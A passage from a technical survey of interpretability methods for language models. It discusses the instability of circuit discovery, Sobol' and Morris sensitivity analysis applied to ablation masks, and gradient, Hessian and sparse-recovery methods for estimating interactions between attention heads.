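The bootstrap figures may overstate the instability. Bootstrap samples should differ from one another about as much as new datasets of the same size do, yet the circuits found from them overlap much less. The bootstrap circuits also match the full model much less well. On the IOI task, Llama-3.2-1B's bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than the resampling. A small difference between circuits also lowers the Jaccard index a lot when the circuits are small, and many of those found in the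 Llama models had fewer than 30 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score only 0.75.

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed could change the circuit even more. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with the one they took as the median. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. Six of the seven Greater-Than circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer one over another. In GPT-2 small, 330 Greater-Than circuits found with different data and settings together used 464 edges, only seven of which appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

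Some of this instability is avoidable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) replaces the fixed number of top-scoring components with a threshold on how often a component is selected across 1,000 random deletions, and abstains on borderline cases. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily across 40 random seeds on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large image dataset, even for the least stable classes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) changes the scoring. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradients at each step between the corrupted and clean inputs, while the new method weights each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. Its circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

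Adding prompts cannot remove variation caused by the wording of the task. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates split into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over both groups becomes more stable with more prompts, but it may not describe the circuits in either group.

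Templates also affect how many prompts an interaction estimate needs if the claim is meant to cover new wordings. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, 100 from each of ten templates, and the interactions on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so the 1,000 prompts give about the same precision as 92 independent ones.

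## How does global sensitivity analysis measure interactions?

Global sensitivity analysis attributes the variation in a model's output to its inputs while varying all of them at once. Engineers and statisticians developed it for computer simulations of chemical reactions, the climate and other systems with many uncertain inputs. Most modellers still change one input at a time, which is the equivalent of single ablations. *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey in which only about 4% of the 2014 modelling papers with a sensitivity analysis used a global method.

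Global sensitivity analysis applies to ablation if we treat each component as an input with two states, kept or ablated, and the metric as the output. The variance of the metric over random masks is then a sum of contributions from single components, pairs, triples and larger sets, so each set has a share of the total.

### Splitting the variance

Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved the decomposition behind these shares. Suppose a function f has n inputs, drawn independently from distributions that the researcher has declared. Writing E for an average over the inputs that are not held fixed, the terms are

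f₀ = E[f]

f_i = E[f given x_i] − f₀

f_ij = E[f given x_i and x_j] − f_i − f_j − f₀

and so on up to the term for all n inputs. Each term is whatever the smaller terms have left unexplained, so together they add up to f.

Every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. For example, averaging f_ij over x_j leaves E[f given x_i] − f_i − f₀, which is zero by the definition of f_i. Any two different terms are uncorrelated because at least one input appears in only one of them, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. The variance of f, written D, is therefore the sum of the variances of the terms, D(T), over all non-empty sets T.

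The zero-average property also makes the terms unique. If terms with this property add up to f, averaging f over all the inputs leaves only the constant, which must be E[f]. Averaging over all the inputs except x_i leaves the constant plus the term for x_i, which fixes that term. The same argument then fixes the terms for pairs and larger sets of inputs. A different input distribution gives different averages and so different terms.

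For masks that keep each component with probability one half, the terms are already familiar. The Fourier expansion writes v as a sum of parity patterns, each multiplied by its coefficient F(T). A parity pattern averages to zero over any member of T, because keeping or ablating that member flips the sign. By uniqueness, the parity patterns times their coefficients must be the terms of the decomposition. Each pattern is always +1 or −1, so

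D(T) = F(T)².

The coefficients are −0.6 for A, −0.65 for B and −0.5 for the interaction between them. The squares of these coefficients, 0.36, 0.4225 and 0.25, add up to 1.0325, which is the variance of the four values 3.0, 2.7, 2.8 and 0.5. A alone accounts for 35% of the variance, B alone for 41% and the interaction for 24%.

### First-order and total indices

*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) calls the ratio D(T)/D the sensitivity index of the set T. The index is first-order if T has one member and second-order if it has two. With 144 heads there are 2^144 − 1 indices, one for each effect and interaction, which is too many to report. *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) introduced a summary called the total index. The total index of component i is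 the sum of the indices of every set that contains i. It equals the share of variance that would remain, on average, if every component except i were fixed.

The total index of A is 0.35 + 0.24 = 0.59, and B's is 0.65. The pair's share counts towards both, so the total indices add up to more than 1 whenever there are interactions. The table gives the indices for the ideal arrangements from the first section.

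| Arrangement | First-order indices | Second-order index | Total indices | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.46 and 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 and 0.54 | 0 |
| OR | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 | +2.5 |
| AND | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.67 | −2.5 |
| A and B | 0.35 and 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.59 and 0.65 | +2.0 |

A gap between a component's total and first-order index proves that the component interacts with something, but it does not show the direction of the interaction or which other components are involved. Squaring removes the sign, so OR and AND pairs have identical indices. A gap of 0.24 could come from one strong pair, a hundred weak ones or a single interaction among ten components.

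The total index detects components that single ablations miss. For example, each of three interchangeable components has an ablation effect of zero, but a first-order index of 1/7 and a total index of 4/7. A total index of exactly zero means a component makes no difference under any mask, so a researcher can ignore it.

A small total index gives an approximate version of the same guarantee. Sobol′ proves that when a group of inputs is fixed at randomly chosen values, the error, as a fraction of the variance, is less than three times the group's total index at least half the time. For a single on-off component, the error is exactly twice its total index, whether the component is fixed on or off. Treating A as always in place would give an error of 1.18, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting the average metric for every mask.

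A second-order index can also be zero for a pair that interacts strongly. In a larger model, F(i,j) is minus one quarter of the average of I(i,j) over all states of the other components, so interactions with opposite signs can cancel. For example, they cancel completely when the metric is 1 if an odd number of three components are kept and 0 otherwise. The triple then has an index of 1, and every single component and pair has an index of 0.

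### Estimating the indices by sampling

Computing a first-order index directly from its definition requires averaging over many random states of the other components for each sampled state of the component being measured. *Implementation Algorithm*, a short note on the standard procedure, estimates that this takes N² runs per component with samples of size N. For 144 heads and N = 1,000, that is 144 million runs. In 2002, Saltelli found a design that needs far fewer.

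The researcher draws two independent tables of N random masks, here called P and Q, with one row per mask and one column per component. For each component i, a hybrid table P_i copies P except for column i, which comes from Q. The researcher then runs the model on every row of P, Q and the n hybrids, which takes

N(n + 2) runs.

A row of P and the matching row of P_i agree on everything except possibly component i. The difference between their metrics therefore isolates what i does in that context, and half the average squared difference estimates the variance in i's total index:

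total variance of i ≈ (1/2N) Σ [v(P) − v(P_i)]², summed over the N rows.

The half is there because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice their variance.

A row of Q and the matching row of P_i share only the state of component i. Their metrics are otherwise independent, so any tendency for both to be high or low together must come from i acting alone:

first-order variance of i ≈ (1/N) Σ v(Q) [v(P_i) − v(P)].

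Dividing both estimates by the variance of the metric gives the indices. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads with N = 1,000, the design takes 146,000 runs, or about 2.9 days at the 1.7 seconds per mask that Butler and colleagues reported for a larger model. That is 14 times as many masks as measuring every pair of heads in the intact model, but the indices average over all masks and include interactions of every order. The number of runs in the sampling design grows in proportion to the number of components, so it takes fewer runs than testing all pairs once there are more than around 2,000 components.

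Some formulas for the total index are much less accurate than others. Sobol′ proves that the squared-difference formula above never has a higher variance than a competing formula based on products. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) places the squared-difference formula, which it calls Jansen's, among the most accurate for ranking inputs and for estimating their true indices. Using more than two tables gives more comparisons per run, but the runs reuse the same entries and explore fewer distinct states. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that two tables worked better than more, and that using extra runs on the most important inputs helped.

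Squaring makes the total index sensitive to noise. If the metric of an ineffective component changes between runs because of rounding or different prompts, the changes do not cancel, and the component gets a positive total index. A researcher can avoid this by using 32-bit numbers and the same prompts for every mask.

A second set of hybrids, made by copying Q and taking one column from P, lets the researcher estimate all the second-order indices too, because a row of P_i and the matching row of Q_j share only the entries for i and j. This raises the number of runs to 2N(n + 1), or 290,000 for 144 heads. But the estimates are too noisy to find weak pairs. If the metric has a standard deviation of 1 logit across masks, a pair with an average interaction of 0.1 accounts for 0.1²/16, or about 0.0006, of the variance. Detecting a share that small takes roughly 20 million rows, whereas estimating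 the interaction itself and squaring it afterwards takes about 12,600 masks.

### Morris screening

Using tables P and Q wastes runs when components have only two states, because P and Q agree on component i half the time, which makes the hybrid mask identical to the original. Skipping these duplicates reduces the number of runs from 146,000 to about 74,000. A simpler approach is to draw a random mask and flip one component at a time.

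In 1991 Morris proposed a design of this kind for simulations, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. The researcher starts from a random setting of all the inputs and changes them one by one in random order, running the model after each change. Each change gives one elementary effect, the difference in the output divided by the size of the step. Repeating this from r starting points takes r(n + 1) runs and gives r elementary effects for each of the n inputs, measured in different contexts.

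Morris summarised each input by the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects. If both are near zero, this suggests that the input is negligible. A large mean with little spread suggests an effect that simply adds to the others. A large spread indicates either a nonlinear effect or interactions. In ablations, each component is either on or off, so the spread can only come from interactions.

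For masks that keep each component with probability one half, the connection with the variance shares is exact. Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation, over all masks, of the metric with component i kept minus the metric with it ablated. Then

first-order variance = μ²/4, total variance = (μ² + σ²)/4,

and the gap between them is σ²/4. A adds 0.2 when B is present and 2.2 when it is absent, so μ = 1.2 and σ = 1.0. The formulas give 0.36 and 0.61, the same variances as before. The gap between the total and first-order index therefore measures how much a component's effect varies with the state of the others.

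The enumeration of ten IOI heads by Aghilar and colleagues illustrates this spread in a real model. The effect of restoring L8H6 ranged from 0.32 to 1.8, so interactions can account for at most about half of that head's total variance. L9H6 helped in some contexts and hurt in others, and these effects partly cancel in its mean.

Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, address this cancellation. An input whose effects have opposite signs in different contexts can have a mean effect near zero and look unimportant to anyone who ignores the spread. They replace the mean with the mean absolute effect, which on its own ranks inputs reliably. Taking absolute values discards the sign, but comparing the two means recovers it without extra model runs. On a test function with 20 inputs, they compared this measure, computed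 from 210 runs, with total indices estimated from 21,504 runs. They conclude that it keeps many of the advantages of variance-based methods with less computation.

The savings come from using fewer repetitions, typically 10 to 50, rather than from using each run more efficiently. For GPT-2 small's heads, this means 1,450 to 7,250 runs, which take between 41 minutes and 3.4 hours at 1.7 seconds each. With so few contexts, a researcher can miss a component that matters only in rare ones. Suppose a backup head acts only when three particular heads are all ablated, which happens in one random mask in eight. A researcher would miss this 26% of the time with ten contexts and almost never with fifty. If the backup head acted only when eight particular heads were all ablated, the researcher would miss it 82% of the time even with fifty contexts.

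A researcher can use the screening to choose which heads to test in pairs. If 30 heads have a large spread, testing all the pairs among them in the intact model takes only 466 masks.

### The mask distribution is part of the question

In a simulation, the input distribution usually describes real uncertainty, such as a range of plausible reaction rates. Ablations have no such distribution, because a deployed model does not lose each of its heads with probability one half. The researcher has to choose one, and the shares depend on that choice. In the table, the four values of A and B stay fixed, and only how often a mask keeps each component changes.

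| Probability of keeping each component | Share of A alone | Share of B alone | Share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

When masks ablate most components, A and B usually appear without each other, and each adds more than 2 logits, so their effects look almost additive. When masks keep most components, each usually has the other as a backup, and much of the variance comes from the rare masks that remove both. A claim that interactions account for 4% or 47% of the variance therefore means little without the masking probability.

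The probability of keeping each component matters more in a large model. If it is one half, nearly every mask of GPT-2 small ablates between 54 and 90 of the 144 heads. The indices then describe a badly damaged network that may no longer do the task, and the intact model has almost no weight in the average. If it is 0.9, a mask ablates about 14 heads and the model stays closer to normal operation. But the squared Fourier coefficients then no longer give the variance shares, because the parity patterns do not average to zero when keeping a component is more likely than ablating it.

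### When the inputs are dependent

The derivation assumed that fixing some inputs does not change the distribution of the input being averaged over. This assumption fails when the inputs are dependent. Suppose a researcher draws masks that keep both A and B 40% of the time, neither 40% of the time, and each one alone 10% of the time. The variance of the metric is then 1.41. The usual definitions give first-order indices of 0.69 for A and 0.72 for B, which add up to more than 1, and the pair gets a share of −0.42. The total index of A is 0.28, less than its first-order index, which should be impossible.

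The indices are misleading when the presence of component A makes component B likely to be present too, because A's first-order index then includes much of B's effect.

Hooker (2007) proposed a decomposition for dependent inputs that weakens the zero-average condition. Each term only has to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. In the example, A's term accounts for 0.26 of the variance, B's for 0.30 and the interaction for 0.11. The remaining 0.33 comes from the covariance between the terms for A and B, which the decomposition does not assign to either. Owen and Prieur (2017) instead use the Shapley value to divide the variance, which here gives A 0.49 and B 0.51. These shares are never negative and add up to 1, but they do not separate interactions from single effects.

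Researchers who ablate components can usually avoid dependence between inputs, because they draw the masks themselves and can choose each component's state independently. But some common sampling schemes introduce dependence. For example, restoring components in a random order, as for Shapley values, gives masks whose size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n. Two given components are then both present in one third of the masks, instead of the one quarter expected if their states were independent. Dependence is unavoidable if the inputs are the components' natural outputs across prompts, since heads that respond to the same repeated name will vary together.

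### Variance shares in neural networks

Early sensitivity analysis of neural networks changed one part of the input at a time. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2023) describes one example, in which researchers covered different parts of an image with a grey square and monitored an image classifier's output to find the parts it relied on. Fel and co-authors (2021) introduced a global version that masked many image regions at random and ranked them by their total Sobol indices, which include each region's interactions with the others.

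Later work on language models has mostly used the Fourier form of the decomposition and reported surrogate fit, a closely related measure, instead of indices. Sobol′ proves that if a formula includes every term up to some order, the share of variance it misses is the sum of the indices of all higher orders. For masks drawn with probability one half, the R² of the best additive formula is therefore the sum of the first-order indices. For A and B, this R² is 0.76, and the remaining 0.24 is the pair's share of the variance.

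Published fits therefore give variance shares if the researchers used such masks. Banzhaf credits are the coefficients of the best additive formula, so the R² of 0.84 that *SPEX* reported for them on short movie reviews means interactions between words account for at most 16% of the variance. On the longer reviews the limit is 37%, although some of that may be error in the estimated credits. Yavuz's additive fits for groups of twelve neurons suggest that interactions account for no more than about 10% to 16% of the variance.

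Components can interact strongly even when the additive share is high. Sobol′ gives the example of a function that multiplies eight terms, each depending on one input, so that every input changes the effect of every other. The first-order indices still add up to 0.78, so an additive formula would predict most of the function's variation while misrepresenting how the inputs combine. Most of that total comes from two inputs with indices of 0.329 each, and the interaction between them has an index of only 0.110.

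## Can gradients replace double ablations?

Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes 10,296 double ablations. Gradients can cut this to 144 calculations, but the results are less accurate. The gradient of the metric with respect to a component's output is the rate at which the metric changes as that output changes. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives this rate for every component at once. Differentiating a second time estimates how one component interacts with all the others. These estimates are good for small changes to smooth functions, but ablations are often large changes, and a redundant component can have a gradient of zero.

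### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each single ablation. Let a_i be the list of numbers that component i outputs on the clean prompt, δ_i the change that ablation makes to them, and g_i the gradient of the metric with respect to a_i. The estimate is

Δ(i) ≈ −g_i · δ_i,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The minus sign is there because Δ is a drop in the metric.

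For a pair of prompts, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that estimating the effects of all components with gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas patching takes a forward pass for each component. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons on a prompt of 1,024 tokens if each token position counts separately, which is too many to patch individually. Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect and then patch the top ones to measure their true effects.

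Attribution patching gives no information about interactions, because it treats the model as a linear function, in which effects always add. Suppose the gradients give the exact single effects of A and B, 0.2 and 0.3. The method then predicts that ablating both will lower the metric by 0.5, but the real drop is 2.5.

### The second-order term

A better approximation also includes second derivatives, which describe how the gradients themselves change. Let H_ij be the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to each number in a_i and each number in a_j. The full collection of these tables is the Hessian. If the outputs change by δ, the metric changes by about

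Σ g_i · δ_i + ½ Σ δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j,

where the first sum runs over components and the second over all ordered pairs, including each component with itself. Ablating only i leaves g_i · δ_i + ½ δ_iᵀ H_ii δ_i. Ablating i and j gives the corresponding terms for both components, plus two equal cross terms that add up to δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j. Subtracting the single effects leaves only the cross terms, and since Δ measures drops,

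I(i,j) ≈ −δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j.

The Möbius expansion for A and B, 0.5 + 2.2a + 2.3b − 2.0ab, can be treated as a smooth function of a and b, which are 1 when the component is kept and 0 when it is ablated. Its mixed second derivative is −2.0, and ablating both components changes a and b by −1 each, so the estimated interaction is an extra drop of 2.0. This estimate is exact because the expansion has no terms beyond the second order. A real network does have such terms, and the estimate ignores them.

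Researchers first used this mathematics to decide which weights to delete from small networks. In 1990, LeCun, Denker and Solla's Optimal Brain Damage used the second derivative for each weight alone to estimate how much deleting it would increase the training error. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon, published in 1993, also kept the cross terms and used them to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion.

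### One product per component

Writing out the Hessian is impractical. Each head in GPT-2 small adds 768 numbers to the residual stream at each token position, so even at one position the Hessian for all 144 heads has about 12 billion entries. A Hessian-vector product gives the required combinations of entries without computing the table:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store δ for every component.
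2. Run a backward pass to get every gradient, keeping a record of the calculation so that it can be differentiated too.
3. Choose a component j and compute the single number g_j · δ_j, which is its attribution score with the sign reversed.
4. Run a second backward pass to differentiate that number with respect to every component's output. For component i the result is H_ij δ_j. Multiply it by δ_i and reverse the sign to get the estimate of I(i,j).

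The last step measures how j's attribution score would change if i's output changed slightly, which is what an interaction measures. One product therefore gives j's estimated interaction with each of the other 143 heads, and 144 products cover every pair. In general, a researcher needs only n products to get the cross terms for n components, although *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the number on the order of n².

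Zhang and Wang estimate that a product takes about three times as long as a plain backward pass. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, covering all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes the equivalent of about 430 forward passes per prompt instead of 10,296. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction is about 170-fold.

A researcher can also put every component's δ into one product. The result for component i is then the sum of its cross terms with all the others, plus its own term δ_iᵀ H_ii δ_i. This takes little compute and can flag components with large total interactions, although positive and negative terms can cancel. Zhang and Wang describe reading corrections for single components from such a joint product. Those corrections would include the cross terms, but Zhang and Wang's formula contains only the component's own term.

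### The exact formula and its bound

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove an exact version of the second-order formula for a component and its bypass. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the component and the bypass between the two prompts. Their interaction is

I = −δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is an average of the Hessian of the metric with respect to the stream.

We can see why by moving the component a fraction s of the way from its clean value to its corrupted value, and the bypass a fraction t of the way. The four runs that define the interaction are the corners of a square, where s and t are each 0 or 1. The interaction is the difference between the component's effect at t = 0 and its effect at t = 1. Each effect is the sum of the slopes along that side of the square, and the difference between the slopes at two opposite points is the sum of the second derivatives along the line between them.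 H̄ is therefore the Hessian averaged over the whole square, whereas the estimate from a Hessian-vector product uses only the corner where s and t are both 0.

The bound from the first section follows from this formula:

|I| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature in the square).

The first two factors are the lengths of the changes, and the curvature at a point is the largest second derivative in any direction. Halving both changes cuts the bound to a quarter, while the first-order estimates of the single effects fall only by half. The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because a researcher would need to know the curvature everywhere in the square. The proof also requires a twice-differentiable metric. GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions in current models, are twice differentiable, as are softmax and the standard normalisation layers, but ReLU is not.

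Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of each head's average interaction with the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts if the average curvature stays about the same along the way. But the bypass made its full change every time, and the curvature could still vary a lot as the bypass moves. The experiment therefore shows little about whether the curvature at the clean corner matches the average.

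### Comparisons with real ablations

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that compares Hessian cross terms with measured double ablations in a language model. The closest evidence concerns single ablations.

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with true patching effects in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They added each component's second-order term with itself, ½ δ_iᵀ H_ii δ_i, to attribution patching. A second version divides the patch into five equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the second-order term at each. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column uses the gradient averaged over ten points between the clean and patched values.

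| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The second-order term usually helps, but for Pythia-410M a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly represents the rest of the path. Smaller steps fix the overshoot, and in theory five steps cut the remaining error to 1/25 of its bound.

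The factual recall result is harder to explain because five second-order steps and the averaged gradient should both approach the true effect, yet both are off by about 40%. Since they agree closely with each other, some of that error probably comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the estimated and measured interventions.

The second-order correction also helps with individual heads whose effects attribution patching greatly underestimates. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, L4H11 has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, while the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

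Second-order estimates work best when the first-order term is zero. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested this on 303 single ablations of learned features in Pythia-410M. It measured each ablation's effect by the KL divergence, which is how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes. The KL divergence is zero with no ablation and cannot be negative, so its gradient there is zero and the curvature gives the leading term. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured divergence was 0.997. Attribution patching was the better guide to the size of the signed effect on a chosen token.

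*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested predictions about combinations of learned features in 18 settings. Adding pairwise terms improved the ranking of held-out combinations in every setting. This shows that pairwise terms are worth estimating, but not that gradients estimate them well.

Testing the cross terms directly would not need much new data, because the IOI measurements already include double ablations of 44 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with an earlier head or a negative name mover. Someone could compute the Hessian estimates on the same 1,000 prompt pairs and compare them with the ablation results.

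### Why the estimates fail

**Large changes.** A Hessian-vector product uses the curvature at the intact model, so the estimate worsens the further an ablation moves from that point. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along the patch in GPT-2 small, and the median rate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Zeroing a component often changes its output more than substituting values from a similar prompt does. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that did well with values from another prompt did much worse with zeros.

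**Saturated attention.** An attention head distributes its attention with the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If one token's score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and small changes in the scores hardly affect it. For example, if a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 8 and a patch reverses the difference, the weight on the token that originally scored higher falls by 0.999. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.005, and adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.048.

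A piecewise-linear function such as ReLU has no curvature except at its kinks, where the second derivative does not exist. Suppose the metric is 0.5 + 2.5 × min(1, a + b), which makes A and B an ideal OR pair. With both components intact, a + b is 2, so the function is locally flat and all its derivatives are zero. Estimates based on the gradient and Hessian are therefore zero for each component's effect and for their interaction, but the true interaction is 2.5. Smooth activation functions avoid kinks but can still be nearly flat around the intact model.

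The cross term also misses interactions that arise without curvature when one component feeds another, such as the −1 between two components that only copy and add. The Hessian is zero there, but overwriting the copy still erases the change that ablating the original made to it. In the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP layer 0 of GPT-2 small removes input to the layers after it. Its interactions with layers 1, 2 and 3 are −0.286, −0.391 and −0.361, and the Hessian would miss whatever part of these comes from the lost input alone. A researcher can estimate that part separately by ablating i, recording the change in the output of each later component j, and multiplying that change by g_j.

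Some papers use "second-order effect" in a sense unrelated to second derivatives, to mean an effect that travels from one component through later ones to the output. Work on the image-and-text model CLIP, for example, uses the phrase for a neuron's influence through later attention heads.

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

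### AtP* and its bound on missed components

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP*, a modified form of attribution patching, to correct for saturation and cancellation. For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key (the vectors whose match sets the softmax scores) and uses the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. Two of the neurons that this step recovered had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

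They tested the method on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, counting the passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every other method they tried, and AtP* was better at finding the few components that attribution patching missed. The repair for cancellation mattered less when they averaged over many prompts. Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction has an error of 1.0% on Pythia-410M's attention heads, against 2.9% for AtP*. But they wrote their own version of AtP*, and their description of the repair for cancellation differs from the original, so the comparison may not be fair to AtP*.

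Even AtP* can miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the highest-scoring components and patch random subsets of the rest, including each component with the same probability. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that do not. A significance test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%, on the effect of any of the remaining components.

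This check relies on effects being roughly additive. If A has a partner B in the same pool, the comparison estimates A's effect as Δ(A) + p × I(A,B). With p = 0.1, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.4, and a smaller p reduces the bias. More importantly, the limit applies only to individual components. A researcher could correctly conclude that no missed component has an effect above 0.4 and still have missed A and B, which together have an effect of 2.5.

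### Averaging along a path

Averaging gradients over many points between the clean and ablated values corrects for saturation and other curvature. For a single component, the average gradient times δ approaches the exact ablation effect as the number of points grows. This requires one backward pass per point per component. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

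EAP-IG avoids most of this computation by moving all the components along the path together, so it can score them all at once, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. Ten points then take ten backward passes in total, but the scores mix single effects with interactions. For the smooth formula above, A's gradient is 2.2 − 2.0b, which averages 1.2 as b goes from 1 to 0, and B's averages 1.3, and these averages are the Shapley credits.

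*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends path averaging to pairs with a method called Integrated Hessians. It applies the averaging twice, so that the scores of single components and pairs add up to the total effect. When the curvature is constant, each of a pair's two orderings gets a quarter of the joint term, and the remaining half goes to the two components' own scores. For A and B, the own scores are 1.7 and 1.8 and the pair's score is −1.0, which add up to 2.5. Because the pair's score is half the size of the interaction, Integrated Hessians is another credit rule, not an estimate of I. Zhang and Wang used a grid of three by three points, which took 18 backward passes per head, and judged that the method required too much computation for models with 8 billion parameters.

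Estimating I itself would mean averaging the Hessian over a square in which the two components vary independently. The points in that square differ for every pair, so one Hessian-vector product would no longer cover all of a component's partners. A double ablation gives the exact answer with a single forward pass, which makes full averaging pointless for pairs.

A cheaper compromise is to ablate one component for real and use gradients for the other. If a researcher ablates j and runs a backward pass, the change in g_i equals the Hessian term averaged along the whole of j's path. The estimate is

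I(i,j) ≈ −δ_i · (g_i with j ablated − g_i in the intact model),

for components i that come before j. For later ones, the researcher also has to update δ_i, because ablating j changes their outputs. One forward and one backward pass per ablated component cover all its partners, and the result includes serial dependence. In the smooth formula for A and B, this gives exactly 2.0. For strongly redundant components it can still fail. If B is working well within its limits once A is gone, its gradient may be close to zero even though removing it would destroy the behaviour.

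## Can a few strong interactions be found without testing every subset?

A researcher can find a few strong interactions among millions of candidates with a few thousand masks, provided that nearly all the other interactions are close to zero. Each mask removes many components at once and so tests many candidate sets together, and the researcher then works out which sets explain the results. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) traces the idea to Dorfman, who in 1943 proposed pooling soldiers' blood samples to screen for syphilis. One negative test clears everyone in the pool, so if few soldiers are infected, most don't need an individual test.

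### Why sparsity reduces the number of masks

A function is sparse if few of its coefficients are non-zero, and low-order if those few belong to small sets. Suppose v has s non-zero coefficients, each on a set of at most d of the n components. If there are N candidate sets, there are at least (N/s)^s ways to choose the s that matter. Singling out the right choice takes about s × log(N/s) bits of information, and each mask supplies only a limited amount. Since N is at most about n^d, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to

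s · d · log n.

Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, shows that roughly this many random masks are usually enough. The table uses the more exact expression, s × ln(N/s), for 96 attention heads with 200 non-zero coefficients.

| Highest order | Candidate sets | s × ln(N/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,656 | 630 |
| 3 | 147,536 | 1,320 |
| 5 | 64.6 million | 2,540 |

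The last column leaves out a constant factor, which depends on the noise and the mask design. Even if that factor were ten, raising 2,540 masks to 25,400, one GPU would finish in about 12 hours at 1.7 seconds per mask. Ablating all 64.6 million sets would take three and a half years.

Even with fewer model runs, finding the strong interactions can still take a large calculation. The standard tool is the LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. It needs one column of data for every candidate set, which comes to 64.6 million columns at order 5. The methods in this section avoid listing the candidates. Some choose the masks so that the strong sets can be decoded from the results, and others fit a flexible model first and extract the interactions from it.

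### Collisions and peeling, step by step

Decoding is easiest to follow with Möbius coefficients. Suppose there are six components, numbered 1 to 6. Unknown to the researcher, the metric is zero with everything ablated and has three non-zero coefficients: 2.0 for {1}, 1.0 for {2,3} and −0.5 for {2,5}.

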